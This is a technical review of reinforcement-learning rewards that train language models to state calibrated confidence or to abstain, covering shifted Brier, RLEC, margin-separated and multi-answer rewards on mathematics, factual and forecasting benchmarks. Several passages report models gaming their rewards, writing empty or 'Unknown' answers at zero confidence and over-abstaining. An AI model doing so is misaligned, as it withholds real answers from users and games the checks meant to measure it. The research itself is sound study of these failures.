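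Wei and colleagues caused a similar collapse when they replaced their usual language-model grader with a simple rule-based program. The trained model abstained on about 96% of questions, and its scores imply that almost none of its remaining answers were right. A strict grader can cause this by rejecting correct answers with unexpected wording. If it accepts only 60% of correct answers, an answer with an 80% chance of being right has only a 48% chance of being marked correct, and a model with a 50% threshold should withhold it. The shifted Brier reward has no such threshold, so a calibrated answer with a 48% chance of acceptance still earns more than "Unknown".

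Supervised training can also teach a model to abstain too much. Using a method called R-Tuning, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and made "I don't know" the target answer if all 256 were wrong. The resulting Llama model abstained on 91.3% of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K, although the original model had solved 83.0% of them. The TruthRL model abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

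Reinforcement learning has the advantage of adjusting to what the model currently gets right. Wei and colleagues found that abstention became more common in groups of responses that contained only errors and abstentions, but less common in groups with at least one correct answer. They also tried combining reinforcement learning with labels made beforehand, giving a full point for abstaining on questions that the model had already failed 256 times. Truthfulness on CRAG fell from 37.2 to 32.7, which they attribute to the labels going out of date as the model learned.

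Mohamadi and colleagues began their MATH runs with a short period of ordinary training, mainly to teach the answer format. This may also have reduced the risk of collapse, since a model that already answers well incurs fewer penalties when it tries. After training, they also tried asking the model again whenever it abstained. On the logic puzzles, this raised the accuracy of the model trained with a penalty of 1 from 77.5% to 92.5%. The model had therefore probably abstained on many puzzles it could solve, after a line of reasoning failed. Asking again should help less with forecasts, where the missing information often does not exist yet.

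### One model for every threshold

A model trained with a fixed penalty suits only one attitude to risk. Wu and colleagues tried to train one model for all attitudes to risk, using a method they call Explicit Risk Thresholding. For each training question, they drew a risk threshold t at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt and applied the penalty t/(1 − t). They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems with GRPO and tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

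The model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold. At t = 0, wrong answers and abstentions both earn 0, so the reward gives no reason to abstain. The model still abstained too much there, and its accuracy often fell below that of a model trained only for correctness. It had probably learned to do so on questions with higher thresholds. Wu and colleagues concluded that sampling thresholds made the training signal too noisy, and moved on to models that state their confidence. Mohamadi and colleagues also tried putting the penalty in the prompt, and their model responded in the right direction but only weakly.

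He and colleagues argue that the training method caused this. Because of the normalisation problem described earlier, a group of errors and abstentions favours abstaining just as strongly at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9. Doubling the group size to 16 did not help. The penalty also grows without limit as t approaches 1, so once its size does affect training, questions with high thresholds can outweigh the rest.

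Their method, RLEC (Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets), makes three changes.

1. It drops standard-deviation normalisation.
2. It multiplies all rewards at threshold t by (1 − t)^b, where b controls how much the rewards shrink at high thresholds.
3. It raises b steadily from 0 to 1 over the course of training.

The table shows what a correct answer and a wrong one earn. Abstaining always earns 0.

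| Threshold | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 and −0.11 | 0.95 and −0.11 | 0.9 and −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 and −1 | 0.71 and −0.71 | 0.5 and −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 and −9 | 0.32 and −2.85 | 0.1 and −0.9 |

The expected reward for answering is (1 − t)^(b − 1) × (p − t). The first factor is positive, so the model should answer exactly when p is greater than t, whatever the value of b. With b = 1, averaging the rewards over all thresholds gives half the shifted Brier reward. The last stage of RLEC's training therefore uses the same threshold tests that shifted Brier combines, but one at a time.

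He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 questions, half from mathematics and half from HotpotQA, with thresholds of at most 0.9. They tested it on eight benchmarks in mathematics, factual knowledge and science. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from about 68% to 81%. At the 0.9 threshold, accuracy was still about nine points below the 90% the user had asked for.

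A finer test on two years of AIME problems varied the threshold in steps of 0.01. At low thresholds, the model mostly withheld wrong answers and kept nearly all the correct ones. Abstention continued to rise smoothly as the threshold increased to 0.95, beyond the range used in training.

The ablations give stronger support to dropping normalisation than to the schedule for b. When He and colleagues restored normalisation, the abstention rates at different thresholds became almost identical again. Without it, the model learned to abstain at different rates for different thresholds even with the original penalty (b = 0), although its abstention rate fluctuated sharply during training. With b fixed at 0.5 it learned to do this only after about 400 steps, and with b fixed at 1 it did not.

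By the end of training, however, the models with b fixed at 0 or 0.5 matched the requested accuracy slightly better than the model with a scheduled b, and earned slightly higher scores. He and colleagues chose the schedule because it best preserved accuracy when the model had to answer every question. On that measure, it beat b = 0.5 by less than one percentage point on average, largely because of AIME. They trained each version only once, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

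### Comparison with models that state a confidence

He and colleagues also trained models with the shifted Brier reward, again without normalisation, and turned each answer into an abstention if its stated confidence was below a threshold t. Their main score gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, averaged over ten values of t from 0 to 0.9. They also measured how far, on average, accuracy fell short of the threshold. The table pools all the test questions.

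| Model | Accuracy when always answering | Average score | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted Brier, 4 billion parameters | 57.35% | 0.235 | 0.090 |
| RLEC, 4 billion parameters | 57.40% | 0.214 | 0.013 |
| Shifted Brier, 30 billion parameters | 64.24% | 0.236 | 0.025 |
| RLEC, 30 billion parameters | 64.14% | 0.261 | 0.001 |

The smaller RLEC model's apparent advantage in shortfall is probably an artefact. He and colleagues count a model's accuracy as zero at any threshold where it answers nothing. A model that never states 90% confidence therefore has a shortfall of 0.9 at the highest threshold, which adds 0.9/10 = 0.09 to its average. The smaller shifted Brier model has exactly this average, both overall and on GSM8K, where it got 93% of the problems right. It seems to have met every threshold up to 0.8 and been too cautious to answer at 0.9, which the measure counts as overconfidence.

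At 30 billion parameters, RLEC did better overall on both measures. It scored higher on GSM8K and the three knowledge benchmarks, but the shifted Brier model scored slightly higher on the other four, which cover mathematics and science. On the two hardest knowledge benchmarks, both models scored below zero at both sizes, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

Mohamadi and colleagues compared Reinforced Hesitation with a model trained to state its confidence, using a method like that of Damani and colleagues. The two did equally well on MATH when errors carried no penalty, and Reinforced Hesitation did better when there was a penalty, especially a large one. But Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty, whereas a single model that states its confidence has to work for every user, whatever penalty they place on errors.

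### A decision or a probability

Rewarded abstention suits users who need a decision and would not know how to use a probability. The model learns when to abstain, so it needs no added rule to convert confidence into action. This training can also give finer control over abstention. The shifted Brier model that He and colleagues tested stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1, so moving the threshold from 0.72 to 0.78 could not change which questions it answered, while RLEC responded to such changes.

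The user has to choose a threshold before seeing the answer, and Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely specify one. An abstention also discards the best guess and its probability of being right. At a threshold of 50%, "I don't know" can mean that the best guess has a 45% chance of being right or a 1% chance.

A model that states a probability with its answer gives users both its guess and its estimated chance of being right. One user can then act on answers rated at least 10% likely and another can require 90%, without retraining the model or asking it again. Comparing the probability with a threshold is enough to make a decision, but recovering a probability from decisions requires asking the model the same question at many thresholds, and its sampled answers may not be consistent. The advantage of stated probabilities depends on calibration. If a model states 80% for answers that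 are right half the time, a user who relies on that number will make bad decisions at any threshold between 50% and 80%.

RLEC narrows the gap because a user can set t = 0 to ask for the best guess, a setting that a model trained with one fixed penalty lacks. In this mode, the smaller model's accuracy was 57.4%, close to the 58.2% that a model trained only for correctness achieved.

When a model abstains, the reader loses its best guess, which matters more in open-ended forecasting than in most question answering. Suppose a model faces 100 questions and has a 10% chance of being right on each. The best policy under TruthRL's reward is to say "I don't know" every time, while under the shifted Brier reward it is to answer every question at 10% confidence and get about ten right. An analyst who can investigate several possibilities would want those answers, though a reader looking for a single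 reliable prediction might not. To keep such guesses and still let the model abstain, a designer would need to set the confidence threshold for answering below 10%, which means penalizing a wrong answer by less than one ninth of a point.

None of these experiments used forecasting questions. On a logic puzzle or a mathematics problem, a model can often become nearly certain by working through the steps, which makes it easier to separate questions worth answering from the rest. A forecaster may still give an event a 30% chance after reading all the available evidence, and each question resolves only once, so the outcome is little help in judging whether 30% was above or below the right threshold for answering.

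## Training experiments that separate confidence from the answer or score several answers

The shifted Brier reward gives each response a single score, so an overconfident model can avoid the penalty either by lowering its confidence or by replacing its answer with "Unknown". Several groups have changed the reward or the training in ways that could keep a model from switching to "Unknown" to avoid the penalty. They tested these changes on mathematics, code, factual questions and medical diagnosis, but not on forecasting, so their results are only indirect evidence about "Unknown" forecasts.

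### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) have the model write its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. They sample eight responses per question and compute two rewards for each response.

1. The text before the marker earns a, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
2. The stated confidence earns −|q − T|. The target T is halfway between a and the share of the eight responses that are correct.
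3. GRPO turns each reward into its own advantage, and each advantage affects only the words it belongs to.

"Unknown" now earns 0, like any wrong name, and stating a low confidence does not raise that reward. A guess with a 10% chance of being correct earns 0.1 more than "Unknown" on average, compared with 0.01 more under the shifted Brier reward. The answer and the confidence are not fully separated, because the same weights produce both and training one can still change the other.

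The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| Shifted Brier | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Separate rewards and advantages | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| The same method without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

Separate training kept the full accuracy of the correctness-only model, which reached 60.4% when it did not have to state a confidence. Its lead over shifted Brier comes mostly from small competition sets. Both methods scored 90.2% on the larger MATH-500, while on the 2024 AIME separate training scored 41.6% and shifted Brier 32.8%, a difference of fewer than three problems out of 30. But separate training was also more accurate on all five benchmarks with both Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

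Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that the goals of accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model. If the model is more confident when it is correct, making correct responses more frequent raises its average confidence, which is already too high. However, the proof treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target for its confidence. Suppose a model is right half the time and states 90% confidence when right and 80% when wrong. Its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 35 points. If it becomes right 60% of the time, its average confidence rises to 86%, but the gap shrinks to 26 points. Better answers improve calibration here, so the comparison of training with and without separation is stronger evidence for the method than the proof is.

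Like other rewards based on an absolute gap, the confidence reward is not proper. Suppose the share of correct responses is close to p, and the model cannot tell which of its responses are right. The target is then p/2 for a wrong answer and p/2 + 0.5 for a correct one, and the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the more likely target. It would state 5% confidence for an answer with a 10% chance of being correct, and 95% for one with a 90% chance.

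Using the group's results helps less in forecasting than in mathematics. Eight attempts at a mathematics problem may have mixed results, and their success rate is a steadier estimate of p than a single result. If a forecaster writes the same name eight times, the success rate is either 0 or 1 and adds no information beyond a single result. The method needs no extra model and no more samples than ordinary GRPO. Ma and colleagues did not count non-answers or measure how many different answers the model tried.

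### Training the confidence after the answer, or in another network

*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) trains a model only to state its confidence in an answer it has already given. The reward is the log score, which Tan and colleagues describe as clipped. Because the answer is fixed, as in a binary question, the model cannot avoid the question by answering "Unknown". This training does not teach the model to find better answers, but a developer could use it as a second stage after training for correctness.

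One variant that Ma and colleagues tested suggests that a second training stage can reduce accuracy. They apparently took a finished correctness-only model and trained it for 80 more steps with the pure Brier reward. Average accuracy fell about four points to 56.3%, and calibration error was 0.223. The theory of incentives predicts some loss of accuracy if the reward also affected the words of the answer.

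Wu and colleagues obtain a confidence without having the model state one. They train with PPO, whose critic learns to predict the reward by minimising squared error. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, that error is the Brier score of the critic's prediction, so the critic should learn the probability that the answer is correct. The researchers use its prediction at the last word of the response as the confidence. The critic cannot improve its score by writing "Unknown", because a separate network writes the answers and receives only the correctness reward. Wu and colleagues found this to be a strong baseline. The method requires a second network during training, and users also need that network to get a confidence.

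Their main results measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They calculate the ratio of correct to wrong answers across all abstention thresholds, divide it by the ratio when the model answers everything, and take the logarithm. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, their calibrated 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.806, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. If the logarithm is natural, abstention improved the ratio by a factor of about 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5. When models flagged individual doubtful steps instead of withholding whole solutions, the small model scored 0.183, compared with 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

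This measure compares each model with itself, so the small model's higher score does not mean that it made fewer errors than GPT-5. The measure also does not directly assess calibration. A model that gives every answer the same confidence scores 0 even if that confidence equals its accuracy, because any threshold removes either all of its answers or none.

Lee and Lee (2026) provide an independent comparison in *RL-ARC*. They trained models on mathematics for correctness only, then trained a separate program to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. They also trained models with shifted Brier and with a version of Wu and colleagues' method that combines confidences stated during the reasoning. The table shows results averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

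| Training | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Calibration error | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only, model states confidence | 56.9% | 0.40 | 66.6% | 0.32 |
| Correctness-only, separate estimator | 56.9% | 0.21 | 66.6% | 0.20 |
| Shifted Brier | 54.8% | 0.22 | 66.0% | 0.16 |
| Wu and colleagues' method | 54.8% | 0.23 | 66.0% | 0.17 |

The separate estimator also ranked answers better than shifted Brier did. With Qwen2.5-7B, it gave a correct answer a higher confidence than a wrong one about 72% of the time, against 58% for shifted Brier. With Qwen3-8B, the figures were 83% and 76%. Such an estimator leaves the answers unchanged, so it cannot cause a drift towards "Unknown". But separate estimators vary in quality, and a classifier that Ma and colleagues trained on the probabilities of the output words scored only 57.5% on the same measure.

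Lee and Lee also propose their own reward, for which the model states a second confidence, r, in its reasoning. The reward starts from shifted Brier and subtracts a multiple of (q − r)² when the answer is correct and a multiple of r² when it is wrong. It did slightly better than shifted Brier on both accuracy and calibration error, but the added terms encourage the model to understate its confidence. If both multipliers are 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating q = 40%. A correct name and "Unknown" still get the same score when q and r are both 0%.

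### A minimum gap between correct and wrong answers

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) breaks this tie with a margin-separated reward, under which a correct answer earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) and a wrong one earns −β₂q². Even at 0% confidence, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If β₁ and β₂ share a value β, the reward is one point for correctness plus β times the shifted Brier reward, and β = 1 gives the reward that Chandak and colleagues used. If β₁ and β₂ differ, the reward is no longer proper. With β₂ twice β₁, for example, a model with a 50% chance of being right earns the most on average by stating 33% confidence.

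The researchers trained models to search a copy of Wikipedia and answer questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. The table gives accuracy, with calibration error in brackets.

| Model and test | Correctness-only | Shifted Brier | Margin-separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Natural Questions | 43.1% (0.528) | 22.3% (0.091) | 45.5% (0.303) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HotpotQA | 27.4% (0.699) | 24.3% (0.148) | 29.2% (0.286) |
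| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 61.1% (0.363) | 65.2% (0.221) | 69.3% (0.238) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 54.8% (0.424) | 48.7% (0.330) | 56.8% (0.326) |
| Qwen3-4B, Natural Questions | 45.7% (0.452) | 28.5% (0.115) | 45.5% (0.272) |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 46.6% (0.408) | 36.6% (0.184) | 45.9% (0.269) |

Shifted Brier roughly halved the smallest model's accuracy on Natural Questions. Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking but do not describe what the model wrote. The mean squared gap between its confidence and the outcome was 0.091, the same as its calibration error, and a correct answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one 94.1% of the time. The model may have answered about 31% of the questions at 100% confidence and given wrong answers at 0% confidence to the other 69%, which would produce exactly these scores.

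This resembles the "Unknown" forecasts, although the zero-confidence answers may have been names. It also shows that shifted Brier can do serious harm on ordinary factual questions, not only in forecasting. Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA without such a collapse, but their model received the source paragraphs instead of searching for them.

Overconfidence at the start may explain the difference. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B with a search tool answered 34.3% of Natural Questions correctly. On questions it got wrong both with and without search, before and after training, it stated about 90% confidence on average. If it stated 90% on every question, its average shifted Brier reward would be about −0.19, so always writing "Unknown" would have scored higher. Search seems to make overconfidence worse. On the same set of wrongly answered questions, average confidence rose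 from 88% without search to 95% after correctness-only training with search. The opposite happened when models could run code to solve mathematics problems, perhaps because error messages show when something has gone wrong. Forecasting models that read news articles are more like the search case.

The results also suggest that the collapse was a failure of learning, not something the reward favoured. A model's average shifted Brier reward equals its accuracy minus its mean squared gap. For the smallest model on Natural Questions, this is 0.132 after training with shifted Brier and 0.152 after training with the margin-separated reward. Training with the margin-separated reward thus gave a higher shifted Brier reward than training with shifted Brier itself, and the same is true in five of the table's six rows.

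A third reward in the experiment, a − (q − a)²/3, also leaves a gap between correct and wrong answers. A correct answer at 0% confidence earns two thirds of a point, and a wrong one earns nothing. This makes it harder to credit the gap alone for the margin-separated reward's advantage over this one, which Xuan and colleagues attribute to strict separation. The third reward equals two thirds of the margin-separated reward with both β values at one half, so the two differ only in scale and in the weight of the calibration term. Its accuracy was between 0.7 and 4 points lower than the margin-separated reward's in the six comparisons, whereas shifted Brier's was up to 23 points lower. Having some gap evidently mattered much more than its exact form.

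The gap brought no benefit in another group's experiment on mathematics. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, report 72.0% accuracy with the margin-separated reward and 73.1% with shifted Brier. The gap may help only where shifted Brier would otherwise cause a collapse. It requires no additional samples or models.

### Several guesses with probabilities

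A model that can give several answers can include its second choice as well as its first. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to give K different answers in one response, each with a confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared difference between the K confidences and their outcomes. If a question has only one correct answer, the confidences must add up to no more than 1.

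The multi-outcome Brier score alone rewards further guesses, but only weakly. Chandak and colleagues add 1 to this score, and each name that the model lists with its honest probability p then adds p² to the expected reward. Puri and colleagues give a full point for a correct answer and subtract each squared gap between stated probability and outcome, divided by K. With K = 3, an honest guess therefore adds p − p(1 − p)/3 = (2p + p²)/3 to the expected reward.

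| Probability of the guess | Added by multi-outcome Brier | Added by the new reward, K = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.417 |
| 20% | 0.040 | 0.147 |
| 10% | 0.010 | 0.070 |
| "Unknown" at 0% | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the Brier term by K has the same effect as a minimum gap. With three answers, each earns what it would under the reward with one third of the Brier penalty that Xuan and colleagues tried. Putting "Unknown" in third place gives up seven times as much expected reward as it would under the multi-outcome Brier score. A response with three guesses is also more likely to contain a correct answer to reinforce. If the guesses have probabilities of 10%, 6% and 4%, the response includes the correct name 20% of the time, twice as often as the best guess alone.

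Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers and compared it with a model trained on shifted Brier, which they sampled three times. The test closest to forecasting was a version of HotpotQA with one or both of the relevant paragraphs removed. They also tested on DDXPlus, where the model gives possible diagnoses from a patient's symptoms, and MBPP, where it writes short programs.

| Test and method | Correct answers per set of three | Accuracy of one answer | Words or word parts written |
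|---|---|---|---|
| Modified HotpotQA, three samples | 0.22 | 17% | 1,782 |
| Modified HotpotQA, three answers at once | 0.27 | 19% | 622 |
| DDXPlus, three samples | 0.65 | 55% | 1,378 |
| DDXPlus, three answers at once | 0.77 | 43% | 510 |
| MBPP, three samples | 0.89 | 27% | 518 |
| MBPP, three answers at once | 1.38 | 48% | 251 |

For the model that gives three answers, the accuracy column counts only the first. Its sets of three contained more correct answers on all three tests, but its first answer was right less often on diagnosis. The untrained model, when asked for three answers, already got 37% on programming with its first, so part of the large gain there reflects a weak baseline.

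The answers were also more diverse. On the modified HotpotQA, all the answers in a set were different, compared with 62% when the researchers sampled three times. This is partly because the format rules require different answers, and prompting the shifted Brier model for three answers was enough to raise the figure to 98%. The number of correct answers is better evidence of useful exploration, and the model trained for three answers still produced more of them than the prompted model (0.27 compared with 0.23). The method needs no additional model and generates less text than repeated sampling.

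### A fixed list of options

If the developer lists the possible answers in advance, the model can assign a probability to each one and can no longer avoid a forecast by answering "Unknown". Let πₖ be the model's probability for option k, and let oₖ be 1 if that option is correct and 0 otherwise. With a simple reward, the policy gradient (the average update in reinforcement learning) equals the gradient of the Brier score.

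1. The Brier reward for the whole list is −Σ(πₖ − oₖ)².
2. Its gradient with respect to the model's weights is Σ 2(oₖ − πₖ)∇πₖ.
3. Because ∇πₖ = πₖ∇log πₖ, this equals the average of 2(oₖ − πₖ)∇log πₖ when the model samples options with probabilities πₖ.
4. That average is the policy gradient for a reward of 2(oₖ − πₖ), with πₖ inside the reward held constant.

An option that the model gives a 30% probability therefore earns 1.4 if it is correct and −0.6 if it is not. If the option's true probability is also 30%, its average reward is 0, so training tends to leave the model's estimate unchanged.

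A program can compute the second line directly, so sampling is unnecessary. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) recommend this kind of direct training in *Narrow Decision Models*. They say it reaches the same optimum as the policy gradient of a comparable reward, without the noise. Their system assigns court documents to departments from a list that can include "none of these". Unlike "Unknown", this option counts as correct when no other option applies, so the model gains nothing by choosing it on a hard question whose answer is on the list.

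*SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) trains on the sum of the Brier and log scores over listed options. When a question lacks the evidence needed to answer it, the target is equal probabilities for all options, which extends the 50% hedge to longer lists. In forecasting, any such method requires someone to think of the correct answer before the event.

### Scoring confidence across questions

Shifted Brier scores each confidence against its own outcome, which is always 0 or 1. Rodriguez and Rohrbach argue that in practice this pushes most stated confidences to the ends of the scale, where they no longer help a user rank answers. Their method, CARE, compares answers across different questions.

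1. It pools recent answers from many questions and sorts them by confidence.
2. For a chosen error rate, such as 5%, it finds the lowest confidence threshold τ at which the answers above it stay within that rate.
3. A correct answer gains |q − τ|ᵉ if its confidence is above τ and loses that amount if it is below. For a wrong answer the signs are reversed. The exponent e is a setting.
4. It repeats this for several error rates.

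With e = 2 and τ = 0.5, a correct answer gains 0.04 at 70% confidence and loses 0.04 at 30%. Two further rewards encourage the model to use the whole confidence scale. One is higher for ranges the model rarely uses, and the other is higher for values that few other answers share. Training also keeps a separate reward for correctness.

The researchers measured the share of answers a user could accept while keeping the error rate within 5%. On three mathematics benchmarks, this share was 42.4% with CARE and 0.8% with shifted Brier, although both models were right 73.1% of the time. The measure exaggerates the difference because ties in confidence can lower it sharply. If a model gives 100% confidence to most of its answers and one in ten of those is wrong, no threshold meets the 5% limit and the share is zero. The error rate averaged over all possible shares of accepted answers was 12.5% with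 CARE and 19.3% with shifted Brier. It was 12.8% for a model trained only for correctness and paired with a separately trained classifier.

CARE doesn't require a second model, but it needs enough recent answers to estimate the thresholds. Keeping answers from earlier training steps makes the estimates less noisy, but Rodriguez and Rohrbach found that using only the current model's answers mattered more.

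The threshold reward does not by itself encourage honest probabilities. For any fixed τ and e = 2, a model with less than a 50% chance of being right earns most by stating 0%, and one with more than a 50% chance earns most by stating 100%, so the rewards for varied confidence have to counteract this. The threshold reward also favours answers that are certain to be wrong. At τ = 0.5, "Unknown" at 0% confidence earns 0.25, while a guess with a 10% chance of being correct averages 0.20 at the same confidence. A one-point correctness reward adds an average of 0.10 to the guess, which puts it ahead. At τ = 0.8, however, "Unknown" leads by 0.128 before the correctness reward, so the added 0.10 is too small. Strict error limits tend to produce high thresholds, so CARE could bring back the incentive to write "Unknown" on open-ended forecasts, where the best guess is often more likely to be wrong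 than right.

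## Tests on unfamiliar questions after training

A model that states sensible probabilities on its training questions may have learned to judge its own answers, or it may have learned only how often it is right on questions of that kind. Tests on other datasets help distinguish these cases. They also show how far a user can trust a model that is trained to guess and then has its least confident guesses withheld, which is a simple alternative to having it answer "Unknown".

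### From HotpotQA to other subjects

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA and tested it on six datasets it had not been trained on. These were SimpleQA; TriviaQA, which asks for facts without giving source paragraphs; the mathematics sets MATH-500 and GSM8K; and two multiple-choice tests, CommonsenseQA on everyday knowledge and GPQA on graduate-level science.

| Dataset | Accuracy, correctness-only | Accuracy, shifted Brier | Calibration error, correctness-only | Calibration error, shifted Brier |
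|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.4% | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| TriviaQA | 62.2% | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.8% | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| GPQA | 39.5% | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Nearly all of the gain in accuracy comes from the two mathematics datasets. On the other four, the average difference is 0.2 percentage points. The untrained model solved 46.8% of MATH-500, so on that dataset the shifted Brier reward mostly avoided a loss that correctness-only training caused. With OLMo-2-7B as the starting model instead, average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets was 1.5 points lower than after correctness-only training, and calibration error fell from 0.48 to 0.20. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 0.1 points higher and calibration error fell from 0.29 to 0.17. The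 improvement in calibration is therefore much better established than the improvement in accuracy.

The averages combine errors in opposite directions. On CommonsenseQA, the shifted Brier model was right 91% of the time, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.09 of its calibration error of 0.30, and most of the error must come from underconfidence. On SimpleQA, it was mostly overconfident. If all its errors on each dataset ran in one direction, its average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, even though its accuracy was 79 points higher on CommonsenseQA. The correctness-only model looks well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because it stated 85–100% confidence everywhere, which happens to suit an easy dataset.

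A crude comparison shows that most of the improvement could have come from lowering confidence across all questions, without judging them individually. Average calibration error and the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome were both 0.21, compared with 0.46 for both after correctness-only training. If the model had kept its answers but stated 60% confidence every time, the figures would have been 0.23 and 0.25, respectively. The model did have some ability to judge its individual answers. It gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one 68% of the time on average, but only 55% of the time on GPQA.

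A model that is calibrated on its training questions can become miscalibrated when the mix of questions changes. Suppose half the training questions are easy, with an 80% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. A model that cannot tell them apart gets the highest expected score by stating 50% on every question, and it is perfectly calibrated on the training mix. If 90% of the questions people later ask are hard, the same model still states 50% but is right only 26% of the time, so its calibration error is 0.24.

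### How much the reward contributed

The shifted Brier model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence, which might have improved its calibration regardless of the reward. Damani and colleagues tested this by giving the correctness-only model the same instructions, which lowered its calibration error on the unfamiliar datasets from 0.46 to 0.39. Telling the shifted Brier model to skip the analysis raised its error from 0.21 to 0.26. The reward therefore lowered calibration error much more than the instructions did.

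They also compared several other rewards on the same six datasets.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted Brier | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness point plus log score | 53.6% | 0.21 |
| Correctness-only, then pure Brier on the analysis and confidence | 52.8% | 0.25 |
| Half a point for abstaining | 54% | 0.35 |
| Correctness-only, then pure Brier on the whole response | 0% | 0.00 |

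Training with the log score transferred as well as training with the Brier score, so the improvement does not seem to depend on the exact scoring rule. Training only the analysis and confidence also gave most of the benefit, which suggests that the calibration term can produce it without a correctness term in the same stage of training. The small remaining difference could come from the starting models, since this run started from a finished correctness-only model and the shifted Brier run started from the base model.

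The model in the last row learned to write empty or trivial answers at 0% confidence, as the theory of incentives predicts for pure Brier. It did the same on all six unfamiliar datasets, so a habit of not answering can carry over to new subjects even more completely than calibration does. A ranking by calibration error alone would have put this model first. The shifted Brier model showed no comparable habit. Its accuracy on SimpleQA was within half a point of the correctness-only model's, and its average confidence of 46% would probably have been much lower if it had often written "Unknown" at 0%.

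### From mathematics to factual questions

Damani and colleagues also trained on 15,000 mathematics problems and tested the model on five datasets from other subjects. The shifted Brier reward again gave better calibration than correctness-only training, with an error of 0.25 compared with 0.49, but slightly lower accuracy, at 50.9% compared with 52.5%.

A version that began with supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples, which included uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, had a calibration error of 0.18, but its accuracy dropped to 43.8%. Damani and colleagues at first suspected that fine-tuning had made the model lose knowledge. When they read its responses, they found that it often reached the correct answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against arbitrary numbers on non-mathematical questions raised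 accuracy to 49.8% (the caption of their results table gives 48%). Most of the drop therefore came from how the model filled in the answer field rather than from lost knowledge.

Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. Its calibration error was similar to those of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are far larger, although it answered many fewer questions correctly. This is good evidence that the model did not become badly overconfident outside mathematics. It is weaker evidence that the model's confidence was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, because a model that is nearly always wrong can achieve a low calibration error by stating the same low confidence every time.

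Training on mathematics does not always transfer this well. Damani and colleagues trained a mathematics model with shifted Brier, without the fine-tuning stage, and its calibration error on SimpleQA was 0.54. This was lower than the 0.84 after correctness-only training, but still very high.

### News questions from after the training period

For forecasting, the main evidence comes from OpenForecaster 8B, the final model that Chandak and colleagues trained with the accuracy bonus. They tested it on 302 open-ended questions about events from May to August 2025. The questions came from five news outlets that had not supplied training data, including Al Jazeera and Fox News. To remove unanswerable questions, they kept only those that the model Grok 4.1 Fast could usually answer with a search tool. They also dropped questions whose answers had become public before the test period, and checked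 the rest by hand. A different model from the one used in training graded the answers.

OpenForecaster answered 33% of these questions correctly. Its average shifted Brier score was higher than that of GPT-OSS-120B, a model with about fifteen times as many parameters. It was more accurate than Qwen3-235B but somewhat less accurate than the other large models in the comparison. With 302 questions, the standard error of its accuracy is about 2.7 percentage points, so small differences between models may be due to chance. The tested models' accuracy and Brier scores declined gradually from May to August, as expected for events further beyond their training data.

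On 86 questions from FutureX, a forecasting benchmark, OpenForecaster had the highest accuracy by a large margin and close to the best Brier score. On 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, it did better than DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4-Maverick but clearly worse than GPT-OSS-120B. The FutureX questions were yes-or-no or multiple-choice, so the model had little opportunity to answer "Unknown" in either test.

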